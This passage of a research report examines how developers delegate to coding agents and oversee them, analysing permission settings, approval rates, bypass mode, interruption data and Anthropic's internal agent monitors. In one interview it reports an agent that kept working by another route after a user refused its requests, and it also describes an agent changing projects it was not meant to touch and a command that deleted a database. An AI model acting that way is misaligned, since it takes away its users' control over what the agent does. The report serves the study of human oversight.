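The measure counts anyone with at least one such request, so it would rise even if people only sent more requests of the same kinds as before. In a rough calculation where every request has the same fixed chance of passing each threshold, people would have had to send about 2.8 times as many requests to produce the rise in the one-hour share. That growth would have raised the eight-hour share to only about 6%. So the requests probably got bigger, at least by gpt-5-mini's estimates.

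The researchers checked the model's estimates on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that records how quickly people solve each one. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also tended to be too long, which the researchers believe is partly because the fastest solvers are skilled competitors. The model can evidently tell easy problems from hard ones, but contest problems are short and self-contained, so the check is weak evidence that an eight-hour estimate for work inside a real company's software is accurate. If the model overestimates long jobs, the true share of users who hand over a full day's work is below 25.6%, though a constant error would not by itself make that share rise.

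A large request doesn't mean the user is confident or experienced. Someone who has never programmed can ask in one sentence for a complete game that might take an experienced developer days to build. The estimate is based on what the user asked for, whether or not Codex delivered it. Within a conversation, the first message was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. People seem to hand over the largest piece of work at the start and then refine the result, so one conversation can begin as delegation and continue as collaboration.

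### Tokens and parallel agents

Johnston and colleagues also measured how far Codex had displaced ChatGPT, by comparing the text the two products produced. They counted output tokens, the small units of text that a model writes. Their figures for the three groups are from the weeks before 11 June 2026:

| | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex in 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
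| Codex's share of output tokens over 28 days | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once during the week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill during the week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Fewer than 1% of people on personal plans used Codex, but they accounted for about a sixth of the tokens. A few heavy users can also skew the total within a company. Among engineers on business plans, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens, but its share for the average engineer was only 26.8%. The larger figure therefore doesn't show that most engineers had moved their work to an agent.

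Token counts have a more basic weakness as a measure of delegation. An agent that rewrites the same function three times produces more tokens than one that gets it right the first time, although the user handed over the same task. Agents also produce a lot of text that nobody asked to read. Some Codex tokens don't come from agentic work at all. About 60% of Codex turns used at least one outside tool, and in the other 40% or so Codex only replied. In ChatGPT, about 22% of turns used a tool.

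Running several agents at once is better evidence that people are handing work over, because nobody can follow five agents step by step. The researchers counted two agents as concurrent if their turns overlapped for at least 30 seconds in separate threads. About a third of users outside OpenAI ran agents concurrently during the week, and most of them never ran more than two at once. Among OpenAI staff, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

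A skill is a saved set of instructions that Codex can reuse, such as a team's rules for formatting a report. A user who has saved one can hand over a long procedure in a few words. The share of Codex users who used a skill in a given week rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% in June. Some skills come preinstalled, so part of this growth may reflect features OpenAI added rather than users writing down their own procedures.

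### Runs outside the interactive sessions

Both of Anthropic's Claude Code studies cover interactive sessions only. For the study of decisions, Anthropic left out "headless" runs, in which Claude Code receives a single prompt from the command line and works through it with no conversation. It also left out sessions in other companies' code editors and in software built with Anthropic's development kits. Much of this activity is automatic, and Anthropic can't see these sessions from beginning to end. It acknowledges that non-interactive use is "a substantial share of activity". Johnston and colleagues also exclude runs launched by batch scripts when they measure how long Codex works each day.

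The omitted runs, such as scheduled overnight bug fixes, have the least human input, so people probably make a smaller share of the decisions across all Claude Code work than they do in interactive sessions.

The omission could also distort trends, much as the Claude.ai series became harder to interpret when coding moved out of chat. If developers shift their longest jobs from interactive sessions to scheduled runs, the longest interactive turns get shorter even as people delegate more. Anthropic's data don't rule this out as one cause of the decline after mid-January.

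### Staff at the AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic employees face few of the barriers that hold other users back. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff can use AI and that employees readily share techniques. They acknowledge that the company isn't representative, but suggest it shows what agent use may look like elsewhere once those barriers are gone.

On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, employees ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, or about three agents working around the clock. That figure had grown by nearly 88% since early April. These totals are somewhat high because the researchers removed only gaps longer than 30 minutes, so an agent's 20-minute wait for a user's reply would count as work.

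OpenAI employees outside engineering moved to Codex fastest. In January 2026, the company's legal and recruiting staff did almost none of their AI work in Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. During this period OpenAI ran a company-wide effort to spread Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback. The shift is good evidence that a determined employer can quickly change how its staff work, but weaker evidence that staff elsewhere would make the same choice on their own.

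Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in its employees' Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they succeeded. Anthropic concludes that employees gave Claude more autonomy and got better results. That is a reasonable reading, but interventions per session would also fall if employees split their work into shorter sessions, or if Claude made fewer mistakes while employees watched it just as closely.

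Employees' accounts from the start of this period were more cautious. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 staff, and *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. In the study's usage data, charted by sanand0 in *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, the number of consecutive actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Engineers could evidently let Claude take about twice as many steps between their messages while still believing they couldn't fully delegate most of their work.

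### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

By September 2026, Anthropic was publishing a broader measure of its own, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it works without any human. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It rated more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

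AL4 is close to delegation and AL3 to collaboration, so roughly two thirds of the work was still collaborative. The boundary between the levels is vague because "large portions" and "most" of a task can mean nearly the same thing. If many kinds of work were near that boundary, a modest change in practice could have moved a large share of them across it in six months.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Outsiders may eventually be able to check the ratings. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access to internal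 data comparable to what its employees have.

Anthropic also described how it monitors the agents that do this work. In August, about 30,000 were active at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examined transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious went to people, Mint reports. Business Today adds that the system flagged one or two in every thousand transcripts. These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which human reviewers saw about one in every one or two million this way. Employees also read some of their own agents' work, which these counts don't include.

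### Human attention as the bottleneck

Once agents write most of the code, people's time to review it becomes scarce. In June 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slower parts of a process limit how much time speeding up one part can save.

In Anthropic's October 2026 study of its workforce, agents spent about 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person, according to *Anthropic offers a glimpse of an AI-first workplace* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In a 100-minute session with 80 minutes of waiting, doubling the agent's speed would save 10 minutes, while halving the user's response time would save 40. Anthropic concludes that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents produce.

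Waiting time is an ambiguous measure of attention, though. An agent may be waiting because its user is reading its output carefully, is working with another agent, or has gone home and left the session open. The 80% figure is therefore as consistent with neglect as with close review.

In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, 20% said their work had shifted from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). The share of employees' interactive sessions that Anthropic calls "meta-work", or managing agents, rose from 10% to 22%. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Another spoke of pressure to "use Claude for everything", so these employees may not be delegating entirely by choice.

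In August, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that people worked. According to Infobae, this ratio counts only agents that employees started and compares their hours with human hours on similar tasks. Anthropic counted 30,000 agents that month. If they had all run around the clock, they would have worked about five million hours a week, nearly thirty times the 175,000 hours that its roughly 3,500 employees would work at 50 hours each. Many of the 30,000 may therefore have been idle, or been started by a schedule or by other agents. Published ratios of agent hours to human hours mean little unless the company explains which agents it counted.

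TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) per engineer rose 5.1 times between the end of 2025 and mid-2026. Unless commits got smaller or engineers spent far more time on review, people now review each commit less closely than before. Anthropic says it has found no sign that quality is falling.

Anthropic estimated how long staff outside technical roles would need to read everything their agents write, but press accounts of the result differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports about half the working week, and Infobae reports more than half a working day each week. An employee could fit in half a day of reading, but half a week would displace much of her other work, and she would have to choose which output to leave unread.

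## Permission settings: how often users stop approving each action

Staff who cannot read everything their agents write may still approve each action before it runs. Permission settings and users' answers to permission prompts show how often people do this, so they are the most direct evidence on unattended use. Almost all the published figures come from Anthropic. People approve fewer actions one by one as they use Claude Code more, and they refuse very few of the actions that still need their approval. The figures are much weaker evidence on whether people watch the agent instead, and Anthropic has interpreted them in two different ways.

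### Auto-approval and interruptions by experience

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how often users let Claude Code run on full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that trust builds steadily.

The rise may have causes other than growing trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so newcomers who wanted fewer prompts had to find the setting first. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from people setting up the product the way they like it. Users also accumulate saved allow-rules, and eventually a routine session may need no approvals, even if the user trusts the agent no more than at the start.

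The most experienced users in the data are also unusually heavy users. Anthropic's chart covers only those who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These users may have differed from everyone else from their first week. Some may have reached 750 sessions because they auto-approved actions, since a person who doesn't have to answer prompts can run several sessions at once.

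Interruptions became more common over the same range of experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic explains both trends by suggesting that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The interruption rate may be levelling off among the most experienced users, but Anthropic has too little data on them to be sure.

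A footnote in the study gives other possible reasons for the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input under any style of supervision. Claude Code's default settings also steer newcomers towards approving actions, so the later change may partly reflect the product's design. Anthropic says software suits this kind of supervision unusually well, because people can test and compare the output before releasing it. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may be slower to stop approving each step.

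The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same numbers less favourably, noting that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users don't intervene. That is fair, but it doesn't prove neglect, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and in many short turns a user has nothing to interrupt.

### When the agent stops to ask

Claude stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, and the difference grows with the complexity of the task. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason the work stopped:

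| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To find out how a test went or collect other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could carry on alone with the help they had | 7% |
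| To ask for a password or other access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Anthropic describes these pauses as Claude limiting its own autonomy, meaning that Claude asked when it could have continued. That description fits the 59% of stops in which Claude offered a choice, asked about a vague request or sought approval. It doesn't fit the cases where Claude lacked a password, because it couldn't have continued without one. The same may be true of some requests for test results, if only the user could run the test.

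The pauses help only if they come at the right moments. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop where it should, and that features such as plan mode may affect the pattern. An agent can't ask about a risk it hasn't noticed. In the login repair, it might ask which of two fixes the developer prefers but not ask before overwriting a settings file that her colleagues depend on.

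Claude Code encourages the model to work without clarifying questions in auto mode, so users who switch to it may lose some of these pauses as well as the permission prompts.

### Human involvement in agents that other companies build

The February study also covered agents that Anthropic's customers build on its API. Claude judged from the context of each tool call whether a person was involved, and found some form of human involvement in 73% of calls. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws.

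Anthropic offers two explanations for the difference. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more independence in Claude Code. Anthropic can't measure how experienced its API customers' users are, so it infers the effect of experience from Claude Code.

These percentages are upper bounds. When Anthropic checked a set of labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. A transcript can contain someone's words even though that person isn't directing the agent, for example when an agent screens users' messages for abuse. Correcting the labels would lower the 73%, so people were absent from at least a quarter of calls, and from about a third or more on the most complex tasks.

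The bound covers only involvement visible in the call's context, so it excludes any later review in other systems. The label also includes more than approval, since a person who typed the request and is reading the replies would presumably count as involved even if she never approved an action.

The same study found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A restricted agent can run with nobody present, and Anthropic expects the share of calls under direct human oversight to be no higher than 80%.

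Only 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of jobs that include such a call can still be much higher. If irreversible calls were spread at random, an agent that made 100 calls to finish a job would have a 55% chance of making at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most coding jobs would contain none and most customer-email jobs would contain several. The headline figures don't give the share of irreversible calls that had a person involved, which would be more informative than either percentage alone.

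Sampling by call also gives long jobs more weight. An agent that makes 200 edits counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single meeting reminder.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic reported in its engineering account of auto mode that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

The growing use of allow-rules should have had the opposite effect, lowering the approval rate. People presumably save rules for commands they always approve, and each rule removes those approvals from the count. Suppose a user approves 93 of 100 prompts, then saves rules that remove 50 of the approvals. She now approves 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, although her judgement hasn't changed.

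Something evidently outweighed this effect. Newer models may propose fewer commands that users object to, or users may be paying less attention. The most selective users may have moved to auto mode and stopped answering prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so it may also have measured a different mix of users. The rise from 93% to 97% is therefore poor evidence that users are paying less attention.

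A high approval rate does not prove inattention, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively".

OpenAI's experience shows that a high approval rate is weak evidence that users aren't reading the requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex feature in which a second agent answers requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, the reviewing agent approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%. It doesn't get tired, and it refused about 90% of the overeager actions in OpenAI's artificial test cases. Yet it approved real requests slightly more often than the Claude Code users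 whom Anthropic suspects of not reading. The two sets of requests differed, but Codex's sandbox had already let routine actions through, so if anything the remaining requests should have led to more refusals.

Cases where the right answer is known give better evidence of inattention. In an Anthropic experiment, for example, most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command that replaced one of their ordinary prompts.

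Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual commands. Anthropic cites this difference as a sign that people examine some requests more closely than others.

That is probably right, though rejecting a plan and refusing a command mean different things. A developer may reject a plan she mostly likes because she wants one step changed, while refusing a command more often means the agent is about to do something wrong. A plan is also easier to judge because it describes in prose what she asked for, while a command may be a long line of code whose effect she would have to work out. And people who choose plan mode have already decided they want a chance to object.

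The high rejection rate for plans also fits Anthropic's session data, in which people made most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions. Users seem to focus on what the agent should do and much less on the commands it runs.

### Allow-rules and bypass mode

Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule by hand for shell commands, which are typed instructions, such as `npm test`, that start programs. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, programs such as Python or Node that run whatever code they receive. It considers the interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything.

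The developer with the login bug might get tired of approving a harmless Python script that formats her files, and write a rule that allows any command starting with `python`. The agent could then write a script that deletes a folder and run it without asking. She may still think she is working in Manual mode, because she will keep seeing prompts for other commands. Anthropic's engineers say that many users create such rules for convenience.

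Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule by hand wrote a broad one. If they are shares of rule-writers, the estimate is lower, but about 24% of active users still had a broad rule, and those users could be running arbitrary code without a prompt in Manual mode.

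The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Because saved rules persist, the share can rise even if each person writes only one. The growth shows that more people have written a rule, but it doesn't show that individual users keep loosening their settings.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That group includes both users who once told Claude Code to stop asking about a test command and users who never see a permission prompt. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 62% had used bypass mode.

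The clearest measure of work without any check is the share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, which was 25%. The share of users who work that way could be smaller. If 10 of 100 users each ran 30 sessions a week in bypass mode, and the other 90 each ran 10 with prompts on, bypass mode would account for 300 of 1,200 sessions, or 25%. It is also unclear how much harm these sessions could do, because Anthropic doesn't report how many ran in the isolated environments it recommends.

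Because Anthropic uses a different denominator for almost every figure, each one gives most weight to a different group:

| Counted out of | Figure | Who has the most influence on it |
|---|---|---|
| Active command-line users | 49.5% had a hand-written shell allow-rule | Every user equally, including those who made one rule long ago |
| Users | 62% had used bypass mode or "don't ask again" | Every user equally, including those who did so once |
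| Interactive sessions | 25% started in bypass mode | People who start many sessions |
| Interactive sessions, by experience | Roughly 20% to over 40% ran on full auto-approve | Within each level of experience, people who start many sessions |
| Turns | 5% to 9% interrupted | People who send many prompts |
| Permission prompts | 93%, later 97%, approved | People who have left prompts on |
| API tool calls | 73% had some human involvement | Agents that take many steps |

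The approval rate has the most serious gap for studying unattended use, because people in bypass mode answer almost no prompts and so barely affect it. If every careless user switched to bypass mode, the people still answering prompts would look more careful even though overall oversight had weakened.

The February and June session figures don't form a trend either. Full auto-approve could include sessions that ran under allow-rules, while the 25% figure includes only sessions that began in bypass mode.

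### Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot

None of the companies behind Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot appears to have published the share of users who turn off approval prompts, or how often users approve or refuse them, though they have published other data.

OpenAI's data come closest, but they cover only its own staff. In the illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions, and 9,280 of them stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have waited for the user under manual approval, but with the reviewing agent only three did. About 93% of the actions would have run without a prompt even for someone who had never loosened a setting. Claude Code in Manual mode asks for approval before most edits and commands, so comparing the shares of actions that users approve in Codex and Claude Code would mostly measure differences between the products.

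The same researchers found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without asking, much like the interpreter rules in Claude Code. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another Codex session with its checks turned off. The researchers say frustration with approval prompts drives users to Full Access mode, but they don't say how many use it. They report that Auto-review accounts for most of the tokens used by Codex's desktop app inside OpenAI. Because that figure counts tokens, it gives more weight to long, heavy sessions, which benefit most from fewer stops.

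Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, offers three run modes. According to Cursor, Allowlist runs only the actions that a user has listed in advance, with an optional sandbox for other commands. Auto-review adds a classifier for calls that can't run in the sandbox, and Run Everything removes all checks. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode lead to at least one interruption, meaning that the product stops to ask the user for a decision. In Anthropic's figures, an interruption is the user stopping the agent. Cursor compares the 7% with some business customers that previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked, but the improvement is hard to judge because the first figure is a share of chats and the second is a share of actions.

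A recorded setting may not be the user's choice. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user who always worked in Allowlist mode wrote that the editor kept switching itself to Auto-review, and that a command it ran without approval had deleted a database. This is one complaint, and the settings may work properly for almost everyone. But in a log of settings, this user would appear to have chosen auto-approval.

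GitHub (2026) describes three permission levels for Copilot: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Under Autopilot, agents approve their own actions and retry after errors until the task is complete. GitHub's announcement has no figures on how many people choose each level. Frequent approval requests might lead people to leave the default. In one tester's account, Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), the agent stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another, including every time it checked a word count.

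### Monitoring or inattention

Anthropic concluded from the February data that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight", because the rise in interruptions indicated some active monitoring. Six months later, when it announced auto mode as the default, it argued that many users approve prompts without reading them.

Both claims could be true, because the February one concerns experienced users who have turned prompts off and the August one concerns users who still answer them. But they are hard to reconcile as accounts of human attention. Someone who doesn't read a request when the agent has stopped to wait for her seems unlikely to watch more closely when it doesn't stop. Anthropic could reply that prompts about trivial commands use up attention that people would otherwise give to more important matters, and the 39% rejection rate for plans gives this some support. Both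 claims also suited the company when it made them, the first while it was arguing against rules that would require approval of every action, and the second while it was replacing approval prompts with its own classifier.

The February argument depends on counting interruptions per turn. If experienced users' turns contain more actions, they may interrupt more often per turn and still check less of what the agent does. Anthropic's June 2026 study found about five actions per prompt in novice sessions and about 12 in expert sessions. If the same were true of newcomers' and experienced users' turns, 100 turns would contain 500 actions for newcomers and 1,200 for experienced users. At five interruptions per 100 turns, newcomers would interrupt once per 100 actions. At nine, experienced users would interrupt 0.75 times per 100 actions, which is a quarter less often, even though they interrupt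 almost twice as often per turn.

This example shows only what could happen, because it combines two studies that sorted users differently. The interruption rates were grouped by how many sessions a person had had, and the action counts by how expert the person seemed at a particular task. Someone with 700 sessions may therefore still count as a novice when she asks about an unfamiliar subject.

Interruptions per action fall with experience only if experienced users' turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions as newcomers' turns. When Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, experts' prompts led to only about 40% more actions than novices' prompts. With a 40% increase, experienced users would have seven actions per turn and interrupt about 1.3 times per 100 actions, which is more often than newcomers. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether oversight per action rises or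 falls with experience.

Counting only interruptions also leaves out the permission prompts that newcomers refuse. If 30 of every 100 actions triggered a prompt and newcomers refused 3% of those prompts, the refusals would add almost one intervention per 100 actions and nearly double newcomers' total. Unless Anthropic already counts refusals as interruptions, its comparison understates how often newcomers redirect the agent.

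The reasons for interrupting give a better idea of what users watch for. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrected the agent, which requires following the work. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and a user can notice a stalled agent without reading its work. In 14%, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. The five most common reasons are mainly about getting the work right and finishing it. Preventing a harmful action isn't among them, though it may be among the remaining 32%.

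The two trends also don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Suppose 40% of experienced users' turns ran on auto-approve and nobody ever interrupted them. An interruption rate of 15% in the other 60% would still produce the 9% average. This case is extreme but consistent with the averages. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey study of developers who use coding agents, cites Anthropic's findings and notes that little is known about whether developers who grant more autonomy approve actions more carefully. Anthropic could test its interpretation directly by reporting separate interruption rates for auto-approved sessions and sessions with prompts.

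Many heavy users also run more than one agent at a time. Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most engaged group of users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of a group closer to the middle in engagement. A user running two agents may check on each from time to time, which is looser supervision than "active monitoring" suggests.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* tries to measure supervision directly, with Claude Code records from companies that use the analytics firm's software. It defines supervision as the percentage of a turn's time in which a person is actively involved, and counts 30% or less as low. Supervision was low in 9% of turns outside the longest tenth and in 83% of the longest 0.1%.

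The contrast is much less informative than it looks. Jellyfish measures involvement by the person's activity in Claude Code, so a developer who reads every line as it appears, without typing, counts as uninvolved. The firm defines a turn as a stretch of agent work between human inputs, so a turn can become very long only if nobody types for a long time. Some long turns contained little to supervise. In one, the agent waited more than three hours for an automated build and test process to finish. Jellyfish also can't distinguish an interruption from a user adding helpful context, so its data can neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's interpretation.

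Fatigue seems to be at least part of the reason people turn prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about how coding agents handle files. Auto-approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't make an action's effect clear contributed to 31. The study concludes that users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic says its customer Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Willison, who works for neither company, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

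Users may turn off approval prompts out of fatigue or trust, and the reason matters for monitoring. A developer who trusts the agent may still check its work, since she knows where it tends to go wrong, while one who is tired of being asked has less reason to keep watching. The 290 reports can't show how many users belong to each group, because users whose agents never damaged a file had little reason to write one.

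## Surveys and interviews: what users say they approve and why

Logs of permission settings show that many people stop approving each action, but they don't record why, or how closely people who still approve each action read what they approve. Surveys and interviews from 2025 and 2026 partly fill these gaps. Most developers describe themselves as careful, yet most also say they often approve some kinds of action without a close look. Those who give their agents more freedom report less scrutiny. The samples are small and self-selected, so the percentages are rough and often less informative than the reasons people give.

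### Reading, skimming and clicking through

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the interviews to write a survey that 115 practitioners completed. Eight said they hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, so only 107 answered the questions about permissions. The eight may include people whose settings suppress every prompt. If so, these answers, like the logged approval rate, leave out some of the least supervised use.

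Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle a request. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default. Elsewhere in the survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. At least 24 people therefore said they pay close attention but did not say they read requests carefully. Some of them may skim but think they notice what matters, and others may have given a more flattering answer to a more general question.

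People say they check requests more carefully when more is at stake. About 77% say they do so when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. But 34% said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests he "stopped caring". Another said he often approves requests without much thought because he is rushing to deliver something.

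Trust came up more often when people explained what they allow. Of the respondents, 57% are more likely to grant a request if they have had good experience with the tool or its maker has a good reputation, and 32% supervise an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. Trust and fatigue can therefore both affect the same person. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect habit or a deadline.

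Many respondents also named things they would never allow. About 62% ruled out access to sensitive data, 56% administrator rights and 23% deletion. Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent, though. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and continued by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within his limits. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't have helped him, because he had given permission for all of those changes.

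### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* gives the most direct figures on unread approvals. In August and September 2026, its survey asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The lowest share, 21%, often approved reading secrets or other sensitive files this way, and the highest, 36%, often approved access to the internet, outside services or connected tools. The other types included handling customer or regulated data, changing production settings and running destructive commands.

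Overall, 64% of developers (130 of 203) often approved at least one type without close review, and the same developers tended to do so for several types. If 21% did so for each type, independently of the others, about 81% would do so for at least one. The actual figure is lower, even though the share for most types was above 21%.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even careful code review can miss a harmful action. In the login repair, the developer could have read every changed line and still approved a command that sent the project's passwords to an outside server, because the command would leave no trace in the code. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new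 code, less often approved four of the action types without close review, including destructive commands and reading secrets.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after controls for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who know about incidents may judge their own habits more harshly, which would produce a gap even if they behaved no differently.

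Approvals given "without close review" include harmless ones. A developer who approves the same test command for the fiftieth time has little to read, and the researchers describe these approvals as a habit, not a mistake. That excuse is less convincing for approvals that involve secrets or destructive commands.

The researchers also cut 583 submissions to 203, partly to remove bots and fraud. They dropped 251 responses from people recruited through social media and referrals who finished in under 13 minutes, when the survey was designed to take 20 to 30. This was probably sensible, since the six dollars participants could receive gave people a reason to submit fake responses. But the cutoff may also have removed some genuine respondents who rushed through the survey the way they click through prompts, in which case the 64% figure would be too low.

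### Do people who grant more autonomy check more?

The same researchers found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it by reading the remaining requests closely or limiting what the agent can reach. Respondents rated how independently their agents worked in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. In 48 of the 77 pairings of an activity with a type of action, developers who gave more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. The correlations were weak to moderate, from 0.16 to 0.43. None of the 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard showed a significant link.

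The result could be partly circular, since letting an agent work independently is nearly the same as approving its requests without reading them. The researchers reply that autonomy in documentation and research showed no link with approval habits, which suggests that the two questions measured different things. That is a fair reply but not a conclusive one. The researchers also didn't ask about allow-rules, so two developers with the same approval habits may have been answering very different prompts. And with about 200 respondents, the study could easily have missed a slight tendency to add safeguards.

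In February 2026, Anthropic argued that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. The survey didn't test this claim. It found that 57% of respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, but the researchers leave for later work the hypothesis that these are the people who read requests less closely. The findings therefore count against the general idea that people who delegate more take other precautions, but not directly against Anthropic's claim.

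The amount of freedom an agent gets seems to depend more on its user than on the activity. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy ratings, and differences between activities explained about 2%. The rest reflects how particular developers rated particular activities, along with measurement error. Higher stakes did not bring closer review either. For example, the 65 respondents working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical harm, approved six of the seven types without close review more often than other developers did.

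Supervision is also tiring. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and this was somewhat more common among people who found approval requests and other interruptions demanding. That fits the fatigue explanation, but the correlation was only 0.22. When the researchers asked what would persuade people to grant more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on the agent, a better view of its work or a way to undo its mistakes.

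### Four forms of oversight

Approval prompts are only part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight:

- Prior control means setting limits before the work starts. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another simply used the default settings.
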